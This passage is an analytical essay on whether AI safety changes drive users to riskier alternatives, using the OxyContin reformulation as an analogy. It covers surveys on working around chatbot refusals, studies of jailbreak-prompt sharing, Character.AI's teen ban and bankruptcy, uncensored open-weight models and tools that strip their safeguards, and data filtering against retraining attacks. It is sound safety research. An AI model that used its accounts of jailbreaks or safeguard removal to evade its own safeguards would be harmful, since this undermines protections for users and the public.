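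Drug companies pay for the system that produced these figures. Purdue launched it in 2001, and Denver's public hospital authority now owns it. Most makers of prescription opioids subscribe, partly to meet the FDA's requirements for monitoring their products. According to the researchers, subscribers take no part in collecting or analysing the data and never see the raw records. That protects the data from direct interference, but the system still depends on money from companies that would like their safer products to look successful. This is a reason for some caution about the exact figure, but a fall of 89% is too large to dismiss because of it.

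### What diversion requires

An old product can keep reaching people after its withdrawal only if someone still supplies it legally, as Canadian pharmacies did with OxyContin and as AI companies do when they sell old models through an API. The people who have lost it must also be willing to pay more than it costs where it is still sold. In February 2011, an 80-milligram OxyContin sold for $35 on the street in Windsor. At the average American price that StreetRx recorded for the original that year, the same pill would have sold for about $112. The two currencies were worth about the same, so people could make a large profit by taking the pills through the tunnel to the United States.

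Finally, the checks at the point of supply must be weak enough for someone to obtain large quantities. Canadian pharmacies could still sell the original pill for almost a year after the warnings, and American buyers still paid more for it than for the new one, but dispensing near the Windsor tunnel returned to normal before Purdue withdrew the original from Canada. Closer attention from doctors and pharmacists seems to have stopped most of the excess dispensing without taking the pill away from patients who used it for pain.

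The same conditions also existed beside the Ambassador Bridge, where no surge occurred. A legal source, a profit and lax checks make diversion possible, but someone still has to organise it. This makes it hard to predict where a surge will start, so a supplier that watches only the places where it expects trouble may miss it.

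## Workarounds and looser rival services

A user who can't get the old chatbot anywhere can still try to make the new one behave like it, or move to a rival service with looser rules.

### Recreating a lost style

Users can't change a commercial model's weights, but they control part of the text it receives. Many chatbots let people save instructions to be added to every new conversation. Someone who misses GPT-4o can ask for warm, informal replies with plenty of jokes, or paste in old conversations as samples to imitate. The new model can then copy the old one's phrases and refer to conversations it never took part in. Anthropic's help page suggests letting the current model draft the instructions.

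Old conversations usually let a new model imitate the earlier one only in part. They show how the earlier model handled the subjects in them, but on other subjects the new model tends to respond as it normally would. Its safety training and any filters around it stay in place, so a user can recover a tone this way without making the chatbot less safe.

But that depends on what the user asks for. An instruction to take the user's side in every argument, or a set of old conversations full of praise, may bring back the flattery the developer was trying to remove.

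No one knows how many people do this or how many are satisfied with the result. The user in Lai's study who said Rui could not exist without GPT-4o would presumably reject any copy, but the people who rebuilt their Soulmate companions on other services were at least willing to try one.

### How many people try to get past a refusal

In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert surveyed 906 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a week (*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, 2025). Of those who answered the question about refusals, 58% said that a chatbot had never refused them anything. Of the 351 people who had met a refusal, 231 had tried to get the answer anyway, about half of them more than once. Those 231 people were 28% of the regular users who answered. Roughly a third of UK adults used a chatbot weekly at the time, so this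 would be about one UK adult in ten.

These people gave three reasons about equally often: entertainment, curiosity about the chatbot's limits, and wanting a particular piece of information. One was writing a book with a gory scene. Another said the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. Women made up 42% of the sample but only 26% of those who had tried, and people who considered themselves good with chatbots tried more often. But when the researchers considered these traits together, none of them reliably predicted who would try.

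The survey counted any attempt to get past a refusal, so a person who reworded an innocent question counts the same as one who used a jailbreak to plan a crime. It didn't cover whether the attempts succeeded. The 28% shows that working around refusals is common among ordinary users, but it is very weak evidence of how many of them are dangerous.

Some people share ready-made jailbreaks online, much as some OxyContin users passed on ways to defeat the new pill. *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of publicly posted jailbreak prompts, found that the prompts generally appeared first on the forum Reddit or the chat service Discord and reached other websites an average of 23 days later. One Discord group's prompts took 109 days to reach websites and 142 to reach Reddit, and the group's comments suggested that members may have been holding them back on purpose. Later in 2023, some websites began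 to offer a model and a jailbreak together as a service, so visitors no longer had to find a prompt themselves.

No workaround stayed the most popular for long in 2023, according to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025). The paper estimated which prompts people were using each day from the votes that visitors gave them on a sharing site called Jailbreak Chat. The estimate assumes that people choose prompts in proportion to their votes, which is plausible for beginners who take whatever is popular.

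Votes don't show how long a workaround lasts before the company blocks it. A prompt may lose its following because it has stopped working or because someone has posted a better one, and only the company's records can show which. These patterns also date from 2023, and developers have since made their models harder to jailbreak. GPT-5.1 Instant, for example, scored better against known jailbreaks, though such a test can't measure resistance to new ones.

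### Who keeps the users when one company refuses more

A user whose request is refused can also take it to another company's model. Researchers can study this choice through LMArena, a public website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models picked at random, and vote for the better answer.

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used these votes to estimate how refusals affect models' market shares. They used a discrete-choice model, which describes statistically how people pick one option from several. It covers whether users send a risky prompt, meaning one that some models will refuse, and which model they prefer given that it might refuse.

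A model of this kind generally works as follows.

1. Each option has a value to the user. For a chatbot, the value rises with the quality of its answers and falls if it refuses.
2. The user picks the option with the highest value, but the researchers add a random element to allow for tastes they can't observe. A better answer therefore wins more often, though not every time.
3. The researchers search for the values that best fit the choices people actually made.
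4. They then change something, such as one company's refusal policy, and calculate how the choices would shift.

In the most common version, called a logit model, the chance of picking chatbot A over chatbot B is:

*chance of picking A = e^(value of A) ÷ (e^(value of A) + e^(value of B))*

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. As an invented example, suppose a strict chatbot's answers have a value of 2, a looser chatbot's answers a value of 1, and any refusal a value of −1. The formula implies that users pick the strict chatbot 73% of the time when both answer, and 12% of the time when it refuses and the other answers. If it refuses half of all risky prompts, users pick it for about 43% of them. But if one prompt in ten is risky, its share of all prompts falls only from 73% to 70%.

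Consistent with this general pattern, Kireyev and Vitorino found that proprietary models, which companies control, gave better answers and had larger market shares than open-source models, although they refused more. Their strictness let weaker open-source models compete for risky prompts. A company that tightens its refusals would thus keep most users with ordinary questions but lose some users with risky questions to lower-quality models.

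The study also considers a rule that would make every model refuse the same things. The weaker models would then lose their one advantage, and the market could become more concentrated among the proprietary companies. In the invented example, if the looser chatbot had to refuse the same half of risky prompts as the strict one, the strict one's share of risky prompts would rise from 43% to about 62%. A common rule would prevent looser rivals from undercutting careful companies, but it would also reduce competition somewhat.

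It is hard to judge how far this applies outside LMArena. Visitors there pay nothing, don't know which models they are comparing, and have no history with them. A real customer has to open another account and perhaps leave years of conversations behind, so fewer would leave over one refusal than the votes imply. But real customers, unlike LMArena visitors, learn which service refuses them and can avoid it next time. For now the votes are one of the few large records of how people react to refusals. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, used nearly 50,000 comparisons from the same site because so little was known about the subject.

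A user may also take only refused requests to another service and keep using the first for everything else. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, 93% of regular users had used ChatGPT, 36% Microsoft's Copilot and 21% Google's Gemini, so many must have used more than one. If a ChatGPT user took refused requests elsewhere, OpenAI would keep the customer, but a looser service would handle the requests that the safeguard was meant to stop.

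The largest services have kept their lead. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026 and found a concentrated market. If refusals are driving people away from the largest services, those people haven't yet spread out across many small rivals.

### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for teenagers

Companion chatbots might be a harder test, because people use them for the kinds of conversation that safety rules most often restrict. Character.AI lets people create fictional characters and talk to them, for entertainment, role-play, company or romance. Sherwood News reported that 52% of Character.AI's American web visitors in the autumn of 2025 were aged 18 to 24, twice ChatGPT's share.

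On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the change followed several lawsuits accusing the company of endangering children. A news report reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC adds that the company first limited teenagers to two hours a day, then began the full ban on 25 November. Teenagers could still use the characters to make videos and stories. The company said it had more than 20 million active users, and its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said about 10% of them were under 18.

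"Some users will churn", Anand said, as quoted in Coinlive's *Character.AI Faces User Backlash After Viral Deletion Prompt Sparks Mass Departures*. A teenager who lost the chat could use the videos instead, pass as an adult, find another companion app or stop using AI companions. Some of these outcomes protect the teenager much more than others, and no public data show how many teenagers chose each one.

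### The revolt of 2026

Character.AI's remaining users rebelled the following spring, after the company made many changes in a short time. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* describes safety changes (new content filters and age checks) as well as many advertisements and tighter limits on free use. The company had also replaced several well-liked models with a set called PipSqueak 2.

Users attacked the changes in hundreds of posts on the r/CharacterAI forum. They set up at least five other forums, with names such as CharacterAIRevolution, to resist the changes or look for alternatives. The company asked for opinions of PipSqueak 2 in a thread that drew about 1,000 comments, nearly all negative. The reporter had never seen a group of users so uniformly upset.

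The comments 404 Media quotes from that thread complain about the writing. One user found PipSqueak 2 far too dramatic, and another called it worse than the models it had replaced. A third person told the reporter it was "lobotomized", meaning that it was generic and narrated action without taking much part in dialogue. Many users therefore had a complaint that looser filters alone wouldn't have settled. This doesn't show that they accepted the filters, since a thread about a new model naturally attracts comments on its style.

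Such complaints began well before the teenage ban. In June 2024 one user told 404 Media that her characters had started repeating themselves, forgetting recent messages and sounding alike.

The change in writing may have been meant to save money. The company's next chief executive, Colin Adams, told a bankruptcy court in October 2026 that it had cut costs by adapting open-weight models instead of developing its own, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Adams doesn't mention PipSqueak 2 in that report, so the connection is only a guess. But a user who found her favourite character dull after the update couldn't tell whether a filter or a cheaper model was to blame, and could call the character "lobotomized" in either case.

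### How many users left

No public figures track Character.AI's users on one consistent measure from before the ban to after the revolt, and the published totals disagree too much to show how the number changed. In late 2025, the company claimed more than 20 million active users, while Coinlive put the number above 28 million and said it had surged, under a headline about mass departures. In a January 2026 lawsuit, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) gave a figure of more than 20 million monthly users. State attorneys general repeated that figure in a court notice in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). A Polish report from the same week, iMagazine's *Character.AI ogłasza upadłość. Miliony użytkowników nie wystarczyły, by opłacić rachunki za AI* (2026), gave about 12 million without a source.

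Comparing the 28 million with the 12 million suggests that Character.AI lost more than half its users in a year. The figures of 20 million suggest that it lost none, but the later ones may repeat the company's old number.

Movement to competitors is no better documented. Companion apps together earned $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as three years earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). People who left Character.AI had many alternatives, but this growth doesn't show that they switched, because it began long before the ban and revenue can also rise when existing customers pay more.

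### Whether safety ruined the company

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In its notice, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". That explanation does not mention customers leaving because the product had been made safer.

Judging by the accounts, the main problem was the cost of running the service. From January to August 2026 the company spent $56.1 million on computing, or about $7 million a month. Its total revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million in a month, so even its best month would not have covered the average computing bill for 2026, let alone staff. It had spent even more on computing in 2024, before the teenage ban. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports the company's own statement that the business would have been unsustainable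 even without its legal problems.

Losing users may have saved the company money in some cases, since every reply costs money to produce and many users paid nothing. Part of its legal bill came from lawsuits over harm the service had allegedly done before the new restrictions. A company can also lose money by being unsafe, though those losses come later than losses from cancelled subscriptions.

### Telling refusals apart from price and tone

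People who argue that competition punishes safety usually mean that a company will lose users if its model refuses more requests than a rival's. Some evidence supports this. Companies with strict models give up part of the market for risky prompts. In Duchesne and Xu's survey, which recruited on a complaints forum, most former ChatGPT users named the safety router as their main reason for leaving.

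An angry user often has several complaints, and the one they mention may not be the one that made them leave. Companies could separate the causes better than outsiders can.

The simplest way to tell why users left is to compare when they left with when the company made each change. If a company tightens its filters in March and raises its prices in June, it can see which month people left. Character.AI made so many changes together in the spring of 2026 that even its own staff would struggle to do this for that period. The teenage ban offers a better test because it applied to only one age group. If teenagers' use collapsed that winter while adults' use stayed level, the ban would be the likely cause and would have had little effect on adults.

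Who leaves also helps show why they left. Departures over refusals should be concentrated among people whose messages the system had refused or rerouted, and departures over price among people who had reached a usage limit or faced a higher bill. A duller model would drive away all kinds of users, including those who had never met a refusal, a group that included most regular users in the UK in 2024.

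The service a user switches to can also suggest why they left. Someone who leaves over refusals has little reason to choose an equally strict rival and may pick a service built on uncensored models, such as Venice.ai. A user who is tired of advertisements might choose a stricter chatbot that has none. After the OxyContin reformulation, many users turned to heroin, but part of the demand went to Opana ER, which people could still crush. This suggests that some of those buyers had wanted a crushable pill.

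A company could also run an experiment in which it refuses the same requests for everyone but randomly varies the wording of the refusals. Withholding a safeguard from a random group of users would be hard to defend. If more users stayed after a brief, polite refusal than after a lecture, then tone caused some of the loss of users that had seemed to result from safety.

Current evidence suggests that competition penalises refusals, mostly on the minority of prompts that draw them. There is much less reason to think that it penalises safety in general. Users showed no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without OpenAI's safety summaries, so a company that adds a safeguard of that kind runs little risk of losing users to a rival that doesn't.

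Character.AI may soon provide a clearer test. The company said in October that it expected to complete a sale by the end of November or early December, and that it would close the service if nobody offered to keep it running. Its users can download their data in the meantime, and 42 attorneys general are trying to stop the company from selling the chat histories, according to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* (2026). If the service closes, all its users will need a new chatbot at once, whether they hated the filters or never noticed them. Rival companion apps differ in price, style and strictness, so their sign-ups in the following weeks would give some idea of which mattered most.

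## Open-weight models that cannot be withdrawn

After a company publishes a model's weights, it can stop offering them, but people who prefer the old version to a safer replacement can still share their copies.

### Stable Diffusion and its filtered successor

In August 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, and let anyone download the weights. It had trained the early versions (1.x) on loosely checked images from the internet. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that these images included pornography and some child sexual abuse material. Stability AI supplied a filter to block sexual images, but people running the model on their own machines could switch it off. Within weeks, a new technique let users teach the model a particular person's face from a few photographs. Some used it to make realistic fake sexual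 images, known as sexual deepfakes, of real people, mostly women, without their consent.

OpenAI had released a comparable image generator, DALL-E 2, that April. It ran only on OpenAI's computers, behind several filters, and Kamachee and colleagues know of no successful large-scale use of it for sexual deepfakes of individuals.

In November 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0. This time it automatically removed adult images from the training data, so the model had little sexual material to learn from and users had no filter to switch off. Fortune (2022) reported that the new version was also worse at depicting celebrities and imitating named artists. Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, attributed those changes to how the model processed text.

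Many users protested. A moderator of one group, quoted by The Decoder, argued that nobody stops an artist's brush from drawing anything. Mostaque replied that users could train the sexual content back in. He added that no critic had given him a comprehensible reason to publish a model trained on both sexual images and pictures of children.

Some users also complained that 2.0 was worse at drawing people, because the filter had thrown out many harmless pictures of them. Version 2.1 followed on 7 December with a looser filter that still removed adult content but wrongly removed fewer images. "We listened to our users and adjusted the filters," Stability AI wrote in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022). The next major version, SDXL, came out in July 2023. Kamachee and colleagues infer from how people used it that Stability AI had gone back to training on sexual images,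 though the company's technical report didn't describe the data.

To see which versions people preferred for sexual images, one study counted modified models on Civitai, a website where users share their own variants of image generators.

| Version | Variants tagged as sexual | Sexual variants per 100 others |
|---|---|---|
| 1.x (unfiltered) | 37,075 | 49 |
| 2.x (filtered) | 186 | 20 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 69 |

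The filter explains only part of the drop from 37,075 sexual variants to 186, because few people modified 2.x for any purpose. The ratios imply about 930 non-sexual variants of 2.x, compared with about 76,000 of 1.x. Sexual variants were about 200 times rarer for 2.x than for 1.x, and other variants were about 80 times rarer. The filter may have made 2.x less popular in general by spoiling pictures of people, and that effect is hard to separate from its direct effect on sexual variants. People who disliked 2.x didn't need to defeat its safeguard, because they could still use 1.x.

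The tags cover all sexual pictures, including those of invented people. For deepfakes, *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 variants on Civitai with the tag "Celebrity", which had been downloaded 14.9 million times by the end of 2024. At least one of the people tagged this way had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Not all of these variants were for sexual images, but many had tags or descriptions suggesting that they were.

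Hawkins and colleagues also sorted the more popular variants of two model families by hand. They found 810 deepfake variants of Stable Diffusion and 1,271 of Flux, an open-weight model released by another company in August 2024. About 96% targeted women. In roughly four months, the Flux deepfake variants reached about 722,000 downloads on Civitai, nearly as many as the 759,000 for Stable Diffusion's. The study doesn't separate the versions of Stable Diffusion, but its figures suggest that many deepfake makers took up a better model once one was available that could do the same job.

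### What happened when the originals came down

The best-known of the early versions, 1.5, was officially hosted on Hugging Face, the main public website for sharing AI models, until the company Runway removed it in August 2024. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, a researcher had asked Runway a few days earlier why the model was still available. Runway described the removal as a planned deprecation of models it no longer maintained.

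By 7 September, volunteers had put a copy on the same website, under the heading "Legacy deprecated Stable Diffusion models". Around the start of 2025, Hawkins and colleagues recorded more than 3 million downloads a month for version 1.5. In November 2025, the volunteers' page on Hugging Face showed 2.36 million downloads. Most of the people downloading the model may have wanted ordinary pictures, but the withdrawal clearly hadn't made it hard to get.

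Civitai tried a broader removal in May 2025, when it banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies. It gave uploaders a short warning. 404 Media reported that users organised an archive on Discord and moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Many of them also broke Hugging Face's rules, but Kamachee and colleagues note that some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

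The ban probably still reduced access. Five thousand models is only about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai a few months earlier. Others remain on private computers and at least one archive site, but a particular model is now harder to find.

### How uncensored language models spread

Language models spread in much the same way. *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by the company 10a Labs, found 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face that were published between January 2024 and March 2026. An uncensored model is one whose weights someone has altered to stop it refusing requests.

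It also found 8,164 compressed versions, an average of 2.4 per original. A compressed version stores the model's numbers less precisely, so the file is small enough for an ordinary computer, usually with a small loss of quality. Each is also a spare copy, often under someone else's account or on another website, and it stays there if Hugging Face deletes the original.

Different people mostly do the work of removing safeguards and of repackaging the models in compressed form. At least 1,055 accounts published original uncensored models, and 61% of those accounts published only one. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed versions. The busiest takes requests from the public and had about 3,000 discussion threads. Another has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 compressed models, but 10a Labs reports that other people's copies are still in circulation. Action against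 the few large repackagers would affect more of the supply than action against the many makers, but compression is routine and partly automated, so someone else could take it over.

Until late 2025, removing a model's safeguards took some technical knowledge, and people published about 89 new uncensored models a month. After a free tool automated the work, the average was about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. The tool accounted for 54% of new uncensored models in early 2026, which leaves roughly 155 a month from other or unidentified methods. That is well above 89, so the tool probably doesn't explain the whole increase, unless many people used it without saying so.

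### Why applications followed ease of installation

Most people need an application to use a model. On the code-sharing website GitHub, 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that used or recommended an uncensored model. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025.

This growth sped up in mid-2025, before the automated tool increased the supply of models. The acceleration coincided with improvements to Ollama, the registry with one-command installation. Ollama appears in the instructions for 43% of the applications, while direct downloads from Hugging Face appear in only 14%. The Dolphin family, which Ollama offers by default, powers 30% of the applications.

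A programmer building an application needs only one uncensored model that works, so thousands more make little difference. If that model is awkward to install, everyone who tries the application has the same trouble. The timing and the installation instructions both suggest that Ollama caused the growth, though the timing alone doesn't prove it, since open-weight models were also becoming more capable in 2025.

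10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. These were designed for hacking, fraud, writing harmful software or producing content that depends on the lack of safeguards. It called the rest ambiguous because people could use them for lawful or harmful purposes. An AI model sorted the applications, and nobody checked a sample by hand. The applications averaged only about seven "stars", GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, so many may have had hardly any users.

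There is some direct evidence of criminal interest. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums, where experienced users were teaching newcomers to build cheap alternatives to criminal chatbots. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, includes a counter-extremism group's account of someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. Neither source shows how common such use is, because the models run on private machines.

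Some companies host models online so that customers don't have to install them. Venice.ai sells access to 144 models, both mainstream and uncensored. It paid the creator of Dolphin to make an uncensored model that reportedly refuses only 2.2% of requests. By March 2026, hobbyists had published 73 repackaged versions of that model. A government could order Venice.ai to stop serving it, but those copies would remain.

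### How often uncensored models comply

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) tested how much difference the alterations make. The study collected the records of 8,608 repositories on Hugging Face, which are pages that usually hold one model's files each. It then gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones. The requests covered subjects such as fraud, criminal instructions and election disinformation, and were mostly plain questions with no attempt at a jailbreak.

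On average, the unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests and the modified ones with 80.0%. For requests for harmful instructions, such as help with a fraudulent email, the compliance rate rose from almost zero to more than 75%. An AI model judged whether each reply complied, fully or in part, and its judgments matched Sokhansanj's on all but one of 300 replies.

The 19.2% figure depends heavily on which five models were included. One complied with 39% of the requests, and none of the others with more than 18%. Some requests counted as unsafe mainly under Chinese rules on matters such as social stability, so a model that answers them isn't necessarily dangerous.

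The test measured whether a model complied with a request, not how useful its answer was. The modified models rarely produced nonsense, but a fluent plan for a fraud may still not work. Some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion, but the larger models could still be more dangerous because they would usually give more useful answers.

### Why the counts disagree

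Published counts of uncensored models range from about 3,500 to more than 12,000. NPR reported more than 6,000 models made with a single technique for removing safeguards, up from about 600 in 2024.

| Source | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| *Uncensored Open-weight Models* | Original uncensored models, January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 |
| *Uncensored Open-weight Models* | The same originals plus compressed versions, blends of several models, and harmful datasets | 12,360 |
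| Sokhansanj | Repositories matching words such as "uncensored", "jailbreak" or "roleplay", up to September 2025 | 8,608 |
| Lin and colleagues | Models without safeguards, including compressed versions and models that never had any | 11,598 |
| WYSU | Models altered by one technique, May 2026 | Over 6,000 |

The sources disagree mostly because they counted different things. The most downloaded model on Lin and colleagues' list is Mistral-7B-v0.1, which its maker published without safeguards, so nobody had to remove them. Sokhansanj's search for "roleplay" could pick up models meant for harmless storytelling. The figure of 3,471 is the closest to the number of times someone has published a model with its safeguards removed, but it covers only one website and leaves out everything before 2024. The larger totals better indicate how hard the models would be to eliminate, since someone would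 have to find and delete every copy. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models on their list had also spread to five other platforms.

Download counts are even harder to interpret. Sokhansanj's repositories had 43.1 million downloads, but Hugging Face doesn't publish how many people made them. One person may download the same model again for a new computer, and someone who rents computers by the hour may download it again for each rental. The count can also be too low, because a service can download a model once and offer it to thousands of customers, and the total leaves out copies from other websites. For comparison, one ordinary model from Alibaba's Qwen family had 38.4 million downloads at the time.

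### The dispute over restricting weights

The case for restricting open-weight models is that developers cannot withdraw them once they are published. Many users of Stable Diffusion kept the unfiltered versions after a safer one came out. Kamachee and colleagues argue that developers who publish capable video generators without proper safeguards foreseeably contribute to the deepfakes that follow.

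They also reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument that restraint is pointless once someone else has released an unsafe model. They think even imperfect obstacles reduce harm. The evidence on applications supports this view, because small differences in convenience seem to have affected which uncensored models programmers used.

Opponents of restriction reply that it can push people towards models and suppliers that nobody oversees, much as some OxyContin users turned to heroin. Vinicius Santana Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, expects that if governments restricted access without offering an alternative, people would use AI through unofficial channels, countries without their own computing power would depend more on foreign companies, and demand would move to providers outside Western regulation. He cites a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected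 that their employees were using banned AI tools, and an American case involving at least $160 million worth of smuggled AI chips.

These examples show that people evade restrictions on AI, but neither concerns a restriction on weights. They also don't show how many people comply, which matters just as much.

In early 2024, only 1% of the new uncensored-model repositories that 10a Labs counted were based on Chinese models. By the spring of 2025 the share was 55%, and it has since stayed close to half. 10a Labs attributes the change to the wide availability of Qwen rather than to any preference for Chinese models. So if one company stopped publishing weights, people who make uncensored models would probably use another company's. They would have more trouble replacing a model far more capable than anything else they could download.

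Restrictions also hurt people who mean no harm, including hobbyists who want privacy or low prices. Gomes points out that only 30 countries have public cloud data centres with the chips needed for advanced AI. Elsewhere, a downloaded model may be the only one an institution can run on its own equipment. Models without refusals can also help police and security researchers with tasks such as simulating an attack. The developer of the automated tool told NPR that AI models are simply tools, and objected to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable. He is working to keep his software available if the big platforms ban uncensored models.

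Keeping the weights private doesn't guarantee safety either. In late December 2025, people used the image-editing feature of Grok, a closed model from xAI, to make as many as 7,751 sexualised images an hour, according to Kamachee and colleagues. But because the weights were private, xAI could still change the model people were using.

Restriction therefore seems most useful for a model with a dangerous ability that no downloadable model yet has. Where similar models are already public, restriction does less to prevent misuse and still burdens lawful users. Gomes suggests that subsidised access to monitored cloud services could keep more people under oversight, though he accepts that anyone determined to avoid it would still leave. He favours publishing weights widely and building checks into the chips that run them. Those checks would do little to prevent misuse on the many computers people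 already own.

### What a developer can do before release

Training a model to refuse leaves the dangerous knowledge in its weights, so removing the refusals is enough to reach it. A developer can instead filter the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material. Anyone who wants the model to have that knowledge then has to teach it to the model.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this approach on knowledge related to biological weapons and reports that filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Harmless retraining on Wikipedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back, although it weakened two safeguards added after training. The filtered models resisted every kind of attack better than the alternatives, with one exception.

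Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such attack, which processes 300 million tokens, takes about ten hours on a high-end chip and costs about $50. The attacker also needs a suitable collection of texts and the skill to retrain a model. For weapons knowledge, finding the texts may be the greater obstacle.

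Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested protein language models. These models learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins and can predict the effects of mutations. Biologists use them in research, but the models could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Developers usually publish the weights. The team trained models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without data on viral proteins.

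The filter was fairly selective. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. But most of the loss came from one family of viruses, and the filter made almost no difference for some others. The team then retrained the filtered models on the missing data and recovered the lost performance, at a cost of no more than about $80 even for the largest model.

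A newer method goes beyond leaving material out. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text, then used part of what they had removed to push the model away from medicine as it trained. Leaving out some refinements, the two kinds of training step are:

*ordinary step: new weights = old weights − η × g*

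*suppression step: new weights = old weights + c × η × m*

Here g is the gradient for the ordinary text, the direction of change in the weights that most quickly increases the model's errors on that text. Subtracting it makes the model better at predicting the text. Similarly, m is the gradient for the removed medical text, and adding it makes the model worse at medicine. The size of each step depends on η, and c enlarges the suppression steps, by a factor of five in most of the tests. The researchers took one suppression step after every 50 ordinary ones.

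They then retrained each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. At 1.03 billion parameters, a model that had only been filtered needed about 100,000 tokens, while the suppressed model needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. The factor was only three for the smallest model, so the method may work even better on larger models. When a common method was used to remove the knowledge after training, the model needed only about 1.5 times as much retraining as a filtered one. The suppressed model also lost some ability in biology, the nearest subject, but little elsewhere.

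Although twenty times as much, 2.09 million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the text the model originally trained on. The retraining didn't undo everything, since even after a longer attack the suppressed model did worse on medical questions than the filtered one. These amounts aren't comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, which used a model almost seven times larger and tested for a different kind of knowledge.

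Filtering training data suits dangers that depend on specialised knowledge. It would do much less against fraud, because a model that can write a polite business letter can also write a deceptive one. A loose filter may also achieve little. Alibaba said it had filtered sexual content from the training data of its open-weight video generator, Wan 2.1, yet Wan models made up 62% of the sexual video models that Kamachee and colleagues found on Civitai and an archive of it. A filter that is too strict can make the safer model worse at ordinary tasks and give people another reason to keep the old one, as happened with version 2.0 of Stable Diffusion.

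Developers can also test how a model behaves after someone has tried to remove its safeguards, since some people will use it in that form. Before publishing the weights, they can offer the model through their own service, watch how people misuse it, and fix the problems they find. Kamachee and colleagues looked for both practices in the technical reports on ten popular open-weight video generators and found no mention of either.

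## When a safety change lowers total harm, and how far the opioid comparison holds

A safety change increases total harm if enough users switch to a more dangerous alternative. The number it takes depends on how much safer the new version is and how dangerous the alternative is.

### Counting the harm

Drug researchers distinguish the harm of each use from the total harm to society. Alcohol can be a bigger problem for society than a drug that is more dangerous to take, because far more people drink, as *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness* (2011) explains. The Institute of Medicine's *Clearing the Smoke* (2001), an American report on less harmful tobacco products, gives a formula from the policy researchers MacCoun and Reuter:

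*total harm = harm per use × uses per person × number of people*

To apply this to a safety change, let a, w, o, s and q be the shares of the old version's users who accept the new version, work around its safeguards, find the old version elsewhere, switch to a substitute, or quit. The five shares add to 1. Each h below is the average yearly harm from one person's use, including harm to others.

*average harm afterwards = a·h_new + w·h_work + o·h_old + s·h_sub*

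People who quit add nothing to the result. The change reduces harm among existing users if the result is below h_old, the average harm before the change. The formula leaves out a chatbot's benefits, so a person who gives up a helpful chatbot counts as a success.

Suppose, with invented figures, that h_old is 10, h_new is 4 and h_sub is 25. If every user either accepts the new version or switches, total harm breaks even when (10 − 4) ÷ (25 − 4), or about 29%, of users switch. If 20% of users quit, the break-even share rises to about 32%. If 20% instead defeat the new safeguards and do as much harm as before, it falls to about 23%.

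Switching to a substitute can cancel the benefit of any safety change, but it increases total harm only if the substitute is more dangerous than the old version. If the two are equally harmful, the change cannot make things worse, even if everyone switches.

These averages can mislead if it is mainly the heaviest users who leave. Suppose 90% of users have a harm of 5 and the other 10% a harm of 55, so the average is still 10. As before, the new version cuts each person's original harm by 60%, and the substitute multiplies it by 2.5. If only the heaviest 10% switch, average harm rises from 10 to about 16.

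Real use can be even more uneven. In the *Children's passive online measurement pornography services report* from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, one child accounted for more than half the time that all the 8- to 14-year-olds in the study spent on pornography sites. The people most at risk may also be the least likely to accept a safeguard. The Institute of Medicine cites research suggesting that unsafe drivers are the least likely to obey seat-belt laws.

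### New users and a growing market

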